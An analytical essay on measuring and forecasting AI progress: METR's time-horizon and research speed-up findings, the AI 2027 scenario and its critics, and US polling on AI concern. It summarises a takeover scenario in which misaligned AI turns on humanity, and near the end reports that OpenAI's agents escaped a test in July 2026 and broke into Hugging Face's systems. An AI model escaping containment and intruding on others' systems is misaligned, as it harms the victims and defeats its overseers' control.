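In November Naam compared the METR chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. AI could do research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for cases in which researchers gave the AI unclear or impossible instructions. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores would have been 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve.

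A 33-fold gap is very large for anyone deciding what to delegate today, but it is only about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the rate METR reported in November. Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. It is harder to tell whether AI improves equally fast on real work, and he argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

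OpenAI's other figures suggest faster progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of research tasks that AI agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So at success rates in this range, the length of the tasks they could complete more than doubled in seven months.

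METR's formula helps explain how both results can be true. Applied to the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, it gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 15 minutes in October, or a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude, because each curve is based on two points and both 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the data. But they are consistent with agents becoming much better at long tasks and only a little more dependable on short ones.

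Real work is also a biased test, because people choose which tasks to give the AI. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder four-hour tasks than before, so the success rate would understate the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but those tasks are tidier than real work.

How long a task takes a person also predicts only loosely whether AI will succeed at it in real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. A laboratory's average time horizon therefore depends on its mix of work, and could grow just because researchers delegate more monitoring.

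Part of the improvement in completed work may come from running more agents for longer rather than from better models. OpenAI's median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest users spent $23,000 or more.

### How far the evidence reaches

The best-supported claim is that the length of tidy software tasks AI can complete has grown at least exponentially since 2019, doubling about every half a year on average. Accounting for noise in recent measurements or requiring a higher success rate doesn't change this conclusion much. Good evidence also shows that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. METR's study makes it likely that progress accelerated further at Anthropic, but the size of that acceleration is uncertain, and AI's contribution to it is even more uncertain.

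The measurements can't yet show whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. Suppose one time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, while another starts at the same rate but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The second is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after three years. After one year, the first has grown 10-fold and the second 14-fold, a difference that could easily go undetected with an interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours. After two years, the first has grown about 100-fold and the second almost 1,400-fold. Anyone who waits for the measurements to distinguish the two may therefore find out late, and only if METR still has tasks long enough to measure the difference.

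Nobody has properly measured how much AI speeds up human researchers. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. METR (2026) described a similar experiment with programmers in February, reporting that tasks took newly recruited developers about 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. But the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks for which AI may have helped most, so METR thought the real benefit could be much larger. Such experiments will get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will want to work without it.

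Todd's favourite measure is revenue, which reflects whether customers find AI useful. But a company's revenue also grows when it raises prices or wins customers from a competitor, so revenue, like computing power, is not a unit of intelligence.

There is also no long record of how fast AI's judgement is improving. METR has run only one round of its new tests of judgement, which isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. To get one, METR would have to repeat the tests on later models, and its staff would have to agree on what makes an evaluation useful.

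## Distrust of extreme forecasts

METR's measurements can't yet show whether AI progress will keep speeding up, so forecasts have to go beyond them. The best known is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the story. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay in the race. By about 2029 machines do most of the economy's work. If the machines' goals differ from what their developers intended, they could turn on humanity as early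 as 2030. If the goals match, fewer than a hundred company bosses and government officials end up with most of the power.

Many people dismissed "AI 2027" as science fiction. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that the forecast didn't seem to rest on scientific evidence. The title also sounded more certain than the authors were. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, which he thought equally likely to come before or after that date, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

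"Science fiction" can mean that the story is too specific or that the pace is unbelievable. The first complaint is correct but much less serious than the second. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the team gave the particular goals of its fictional AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because exact goals are so hard to predict. A story with five steps, each with a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, has a 17% chance overall. But many other stories also lead to superintelligence by 2028, so a reader can reject this one and still worry about the date.

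### Choosing the middle option

People may reject an extreme forecast simply because it is at the end of the range. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) studied this habit in choices between products in *Choice in Context*. People offered two cameras, at about $170 and $240, split evenly between them. When another group was also offered a third at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The $240 camera was more popular with the second group because it was in the middle.

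A reader who sees forecasts of 2027, 2040 and "never" may settle on 2040 because it seems moderate. If the forecasts were next month, 2027 and 2040, then 2027 would seem moderate. A six-week delay in training a model likewise sounds drastic compared with doing nothing but mild compared with an international ban.

Choosing the middle forecast is reasonable if the options come from well-informed people who disagree, because the middle then gives some information about expert opinion. Otherwise the choice depends on which forecasts someone decided to list, so alarm can rise or fall without any change in the evidence. AI 2027 may have made 2032 seem like a moderate date for superintelligence, though no experiment has tested that.

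### From 2% to 83%

Doubting extreme claims is easier to defend, because unlikely claims need stronger evidence. Suppose a reader gives AI 2027's forecast of an intelligence explosion a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. She picks five milestones, each three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, she should triple her odds whenever one happens.

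| Milestones that happened | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| 2 | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 36% |
| 4 | 81 to 49 | 62% |
| 5 | 243 to 49 | 83% |

A forecaster who starts at 2% can reach 83% after five moderately good pieces of evidence, without ever seeing a spectacular proof. It would be careless to still say 2% after seeing all five.

The calculation works only if the milestones are independent of each other, apart from their shared link to the forecast. Suppose instead that all five have a common cause, such as heavy investment in AI. That money pays for larger data centres, better test scores and more capable agents whether or not an explosion follows. She would then learn nothing new from the other four milestones after seeing the first, and her estimate should stay at about 6%.

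Missed milestones also count as evidence. If the forecast gives each milestone a 90% chance and its critics give it 30%, a miss is seven times as likely under the critics' view. A reader who initially gave the forecast a 2% chance of being right would give it 19% after four successes and one miss.

AI 2027's early record was good. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and concluded that dismissing such scenarios "seems unwarranted", though it noted that these were the easiest predictions to check. Many sceptics had also expected better AI agents in 2025, so those successes should not have tripled anyone's odds on the scenario.

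By February 2026 the record looked worse. According to the Observer, the forecasters estimated that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace, and that human-level AI would probably arrive between 2029 and 2032. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The overall score was higher mainly because of test results and data centres, which an AI boom without an intelligence explosion would also produce. A reply there notes that AI companies' revenue later overtook the scenario's forecast. But revenue doesn't distinguish a boom from an explosion well either, whereas a speed-up in research does. A reader who started at 2% therefore had little reason to move far until METR's report in November.

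### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the most careful case for assigning extreme forecasts a low initial probability. He argues against the strong claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks the claim needs excellent evidence, which its defenders haven't provided.

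Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before one looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. A reader who initially gives this forecast a 2% chance needs evidence that multiplies her odds by 49 to reach an even chance, while one who starts at one in a million needs evidence that multiplies them by almost a million. The principle doesn't determine what the starting probability should be. World population grew hyperbolically for centuries, so such growth has happened before, but Thorstad notes that it then slowed.

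He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easier ones have been found. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad attributes these declines to the difficulty of the problems rather than to the people working on them, so AI systems doing the research would face the same difficulty.

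The best reply is that chips kept improving exponentially despite the 18-fold decline in research productivity, because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. Research effort on AI could grow in the same way if companies can buy AI systems that do research, as in Alexander's loop. So diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns.

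His next reason is bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets only ten times faster. One slow step, such as building a power station, is enough to hold everything back. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, replies in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that extra research work had already roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic without running into a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which he has seen economists endorse. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will hold research back later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

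Even if progress could speed up only tenfold, a decade of progress would happen in a year. That falls short of the explosion Thorstad doubts, but it might be more than governments could cope with.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has improved performance only linearly, for example in chess ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to extrapolating from hardware, though the chess example is weaker because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that improves exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the next year, is at least a candidate.

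### Insuring against a forecast one doubts

A reader who accepts all of Thorstad's arguments may still want precautions, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. This wish to guard against extreme outcomes raises alarm about AI, offsetting some of the reassurance that comes from doubting extreme claims.

A reader can doubt an extreme forecast and still have reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs 1% of what is at stake and halves the risk of losing everything. If she puts that risk at 6%, the precaution prevents an average loss of 3%, three times its cost. Doubt makes the precaution less valuable, but she would have to put the risk below 2% before it cost more than it saved.

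The insurance argument has a well-known weakness, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks of their own, and a person who considers only one danger can justify almost any precaution against it. A country that stops developing AI may fall behind a rival, and a long delay may postpone a cure for a disease. Anyone who uses the argument has to consider these risks as carefully as the risk of an AI disaster.

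The blogger Zvi recommends preparing for more than one outcome. He says a plan is bad if it relies on superintelligence arriving after 2027, or if it relies on arrival in 2027 and has no fallback. Someone who heeds only the first warning might spend all her savings or drop out of university, then find in the 2030s that she still needs the money or the degree.

### The authors' changing dates

The authors of AI 2027 have revised their own dates several times.

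| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model gives full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
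| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The rows describe different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Coding is fully automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is a system that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than stop using.

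The December delay comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which attributes much of it to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April change, and in August the project called its dates "slightly shorter". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, provides the last row. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

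These revisions count in the authors' favour, because people determined to be afraid probably wouldn't have announced in December 2025 that they expected to wait several more years. But the size of the changes also shows that no single date deserves much confidence. If progress keeps accelerating, a small change in the acceleration can move the predicted date by years.

### The alarm of November 2026

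On 5 November, METR published a report finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the unredacted version.

Cotra first works out how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. For the total to reach four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, tripling the contribution from better methods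 takes nine times as much work from researchers.

Her range for this step is four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she puts the current figure at about ten. That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. She writes that if the speed-up keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, and that the real world was therefore five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and he worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry."

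Speaking for himself, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or bring down the government, according to Mother Jones. He also called for a pause until safety and security were much better.

These forecasts were alarming but mostly stopped short of certainty. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines admitted that the offer makes no sense to people who are sure of doom or utopia, but called that certainty "a super extreme view". Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 should also see a 50% chance that they will still need the money.

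The weakest part of the November update is how Lifland and colleagues used their old model. Even in its most aggressive version, a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They kept only the simulated futures that contained such a speed-up, and in those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This date therefore comes from a small fraction of the simulations of a model that had just failed, for reasons they say they could not establish. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors.

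METR's estimate was uncertain too, and a surprising measurement is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose a forecaster gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, and METR's finding is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. She should then raise her estimate to about 29%. She would need much stronger evidence to treat 1.7 as established. METR's report was not the only reason Lifland and colleagues gave, and they did write "if they're right". But readers could easily miss that qualification in a headline that said the explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

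### The sceptics' answers

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives the most detailed reply. He had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. Among other things, he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic had increased computing power for experiments at twice the usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

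He also finds the staff's reports hard to believe. By his calculation, if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to have the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

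OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI, so the answers understate the total benefit. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Multiplying his two estimates gives a speed-up of about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for models from all developers but leaves much of its 1.9 estimate for Anthropic unexplained. His argument is therefore stronger evidence that AI's share is uncertain than that it is small.

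Tadepalli adds that Google's newest models have caught up with its rivals', although Google's published figures look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research were decisive, he would have expected Google to fall behind. But Google may have caught up by copying its rivals' methods, as Chinese companies do.

His strongest point is that METR studied only AI research. A system could outdo every human at improving AI and still lack the data to master medicine or diplomacy. Davidson similarly became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

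Other sceptics rely on what happens outside tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI 2027 overestimated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks AI can do. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, prefers market indicators to the opinions of people who work in the industry. Markets are useful because investors lose money when they are wrong, but markets can react late, as they did to Covid in February 2020.

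### Many voices and one report

The alarm may also have spread because frightened people make others afraid. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this happens. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When someone voices a fear in public, others think of it more readily, find it more plausible and repeat it, so it comes to mind even more easily.

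Kuran and Sunstein describe two ways this can grow into a cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little assume that everyone else has good reasons for their beliefs. In a reputational cascade, people go along to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside buried chemical waste. News coverage and protests in the late 1970s led the government to move hundreds of families, although Kuran and Sunstein saw little solid evidence that the waste had made residents ill.

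Some features of November 2026 fit this description. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all relied on a report from which Anthropic had redacted the most informative evidence. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay, and she is married to Christiano. Mother Jones calls this community "a small world" and reports that one of METR's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Cotra also relied on the same informal staff polls that Tadepalli used in his first explainer.

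Specialists on a narrow subject usually know each other, and these connections don't make their forecasts wrong, but they affect whether an outsider should count the forecasts as separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and that an expert is three times as likely to be alarmed if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. If she treats three alarmed experts as independent, her estimate rises to 87%. If all three are reacting to the same report, it should rise only to 43%.

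Other facts fit a cascade poorly. METR's investigators changed their minds because of evidence they saw themselves. Cotra and Lifland published their calculations, so Tadepalli could find and dispute the assumption about experiments. Zvi thought dates should move earlier, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Mother Jones reported that even in this community, most people expected the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

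The report had a surprisingly large effect, given that similar evidence was already public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and he thinks people should have changed their forecasts then. Part of the jump in November may therefore reflect the attention the report received. But people also had a good reason to wait for METR, because Anthropic was about to sell shares, and METR, a non-profit that took no payment, had less to gain from an impressive number.

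The alarm was therefore at least partly a response to evidence. But most people who voiced it had to trust METR for that evidence, so their agreement added little to it. Public posts cannot show whether anyone also hid doubts to fit in, but researchers could find out by asking the same people for anonymous forecasts.

A better test of the alarm is whether it eases when the news is reassuring. On 18 November OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Four days later, Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and recalled that some had said METR's report made them feel physically ill. By then Davidson had revised his essay, and his argument now begins with the condition that one takes METR's report "at face value".

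Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis of how fast it is progressing, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. If AI's contribution in that analysis is closer to 1.1 than to 1.7, people who moved their forecast dates earlier in November will have as much reason to move them later again.

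## Public opinion and the measurements

The forecasters who became frightened in November had read METR's report. Most people don't follow such reports, but pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough since 2021 to show whether public concern rises as the technology improves.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the results, from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), alongside some of the models released between polls, and gives METR's time horizons for four of them.

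| Poll | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Released since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | (first poll) |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | GPT-4o |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | o1 (about 40 minutes), DeepSeek R1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | GPT-5 (214 minutes), Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) |

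Concern rose 14 points in less than eight months and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over those three years, the longest time horizon in the table grew about 200-fold.

Concern was still at 38% two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It jumped during the following months, when millions of people tried the program, GPT-4 came out, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. Pew did not ask the question between December and the end of July, so its figures can't separate the effects of these events.

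Other pollsters found that concern fell for a while after 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That share fell to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found it rising again in 2025.

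AI improved throughout, so these people were not simply responding to what it could do. Some may reasonably have been reassured that two years of better chatbots had passed without a catastrophe.

### Why concern levelled off

Pew's question may be too coarse to measure growing alarm, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. But nearly half of Americans still choose another answer, so the share who are more concerned than excited can still rise, and among young adults it has. In 2021, 31% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited. That share was 39% in 2024 (Anadolu Agency, *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), then 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 (Tynes, *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise*, 2026).

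People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the 16-point rise in their concern since 2024 should have lifted the overall figure by about three points, but it rose by only one. Concern among older people therefore probably fell slightly, although the change is small enough to be chance. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) likewise finds that most of the rise among people 30 and over came in the first two years.

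About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Overall concern hardly moved as use spread, so young adults' greater use of AI tools may not explain the difference. Young people may be reacting to their job prospects instead, since the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

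People may also be responding to news and warnings more than to the technology. In *Some of All Fears*, the columnist Andrew Sharp (2026) blames AI insiders, who he thinks amplify every alarming result and frighten people who are too busy to check. He points out that in 2019 OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. By METR's measure, that model could do tasks that take a person about two seconds.

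The political pattern supports part of his account. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so at least one must be responding to something else, such as which politicians and journalists they trust. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and conservatives are more likely to believe him. Deference to AI companies is a less likely explanation, because 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

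People may also fail to notice how fast AI improves. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share who thought it drove worse than people fell by seven points, and the share who thought it gave worse medical advice fell by five. In 2026 Americans still rated AI below people at every task included in both surveys. These are small changes of opinion for three years of rapid progress, though driving and giving advice are very different from the software tasks METR uses.

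However, concern can stay level even when people are responding to the evidence. Someone who expected in 2023 that AI would improve very quickly has learned little from seeing it happen, and can reasonably be as worried as before. That describes some Americans but not most. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, 38% said AI was developing about as fast as they had expected, 8% said more slowly and 51% said faster. Exponential growth bias would produce this surprise, and people who were surprised had a reason to worry sooner.

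Some of them may have done so. In the same poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Between 2025 and 2026, concern rose by eight points on Gallup's similar question and by two on Pew's. Pew's flat trend therefore partly reflects how Pew asks the question, but the earlier fall in Gallup's series is still evidence against a steady link between concern and capability.

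### "Too fast"

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities in both parties said too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

People can answer "too fast" without any idea of a growth curve. They may mean faster than Congress can pass laws or faster than a 58-year-old can retrain, or they may simply dislike AI. None of these pollsters asked how long AI takes to double in ability, or whether that time is getting shorter.

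Most people polled want AI developed more cautiously. In September, 30% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that more people wanted to slow AI than stop it. Voters already favored caution before the events of the summer. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

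Fear of a rival therefore seems much weaker among the public than in Washington. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. The choice was rather easy, though, because the question left out the possible harm from losing the lead.

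### What people say they fear

In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, Americans judged several possible harms from the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

| Possible harm | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% |
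| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the first four could still happen. AI agents have already broken into companies' systems, and employers have barely begun to use the models they can buy today. Only extinction clearly requires machines much more capable than today's, and it worries the fewest people. So most of the stated concern seems to be about what people will do with AI, and only a minority about runaway growth. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

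Misinformation ranks near the top of people's concerns when pollsters ask about technology in general, though ABC's list did not include it. YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Only 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

Speed still matters to people who fear for their jobs, since a slower change would give them longer to find other work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), he also brings up *The Terminator* and says he can do nothing to control where AI goes. A fear like his combines worry about work, images from a film and a sense of helplessness, and a pollster who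 lets him choose only one answer will miss most of it.

The expectation of job losses has tracked AI capability more closely than general concern has. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's polls, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's between April 2025 and March 2026. But in Gallup's polls it fell from 75% to 73% before rising to 79%, and YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. People are much less worried about their own jobs. In March, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21%.

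Researchers could run a simple experiment to find out how much of the concern about AI is about growth. They would ask half of a sample how worried they are about AI, and the other half how worried they would be if it never improved beyond what it is today.

### Experts and other countries

People who work on AI know the most about its progress, yet many are calmer than the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described surveys of more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts to the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. About half of the experts (51%) would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

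Some of this gap probably comes from self-interest, because experts are better placed than truck drivers to profit from AI. The experts also misjudged how often the public interacts with AI. Nearly 80% thought Americans do so several times a day or more, but only 27% of Americans said they did. The expert sample covers the field broadly, whereas the forecasters who raised the alarm in November come from a small part of it that studies catastrophic risks.

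Among the public, people who think they know more about AI are more worried. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Knowing more therefore doesn't reliably calm or frighten people, if these self-assessments are at all accurate.

Pew reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Companies sell much the same models in most rich countries, so concern would be about equal across them if it depended only on capability.

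The gap is smaller when the question is about stopping development. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the results of a poll that Politico commissioned in six countries in mid-September. In Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States, between 45% and 51% of respondents wanted a pause. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average 12% thought this almost certain, but 17% did in the United States, according to Blaze Media's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

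### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This seems like the kind of event that could have frightened the public, because it was real, it involved a machine out of control, and people could understand it without a logarithmic chart.

Polls that repeated an earlier question show little effect from the break-in. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% on 20 September. That was the highest figure since the series began in March, but with 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good. That share had risen by 11 points in the year before the break-in.

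The polls also show no sign that more people began to think AI was moving too fast. In May, 71% already thought so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September survey. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower figure isn't good evidence of a fall either.

Two YouGov headlines suggest a larger effect. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings. By then a researcher had quit Anthropic, saying that AI might wipe out humanity, and Amodei had called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. These polls can't separate the effect of the break-in from the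 effect of the people who talked about it.

Figures on extinction are especially hard to compare, because they depend so much on the wording.

| American poll, 2026 | What respondents agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it | 37% |
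| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of extinction | 33% |

The two September polls differ by 36 points, although they were only about two weeks apart. The near tripling between the first and third rows therefore may not mean that fear of extinction grew over the summer.

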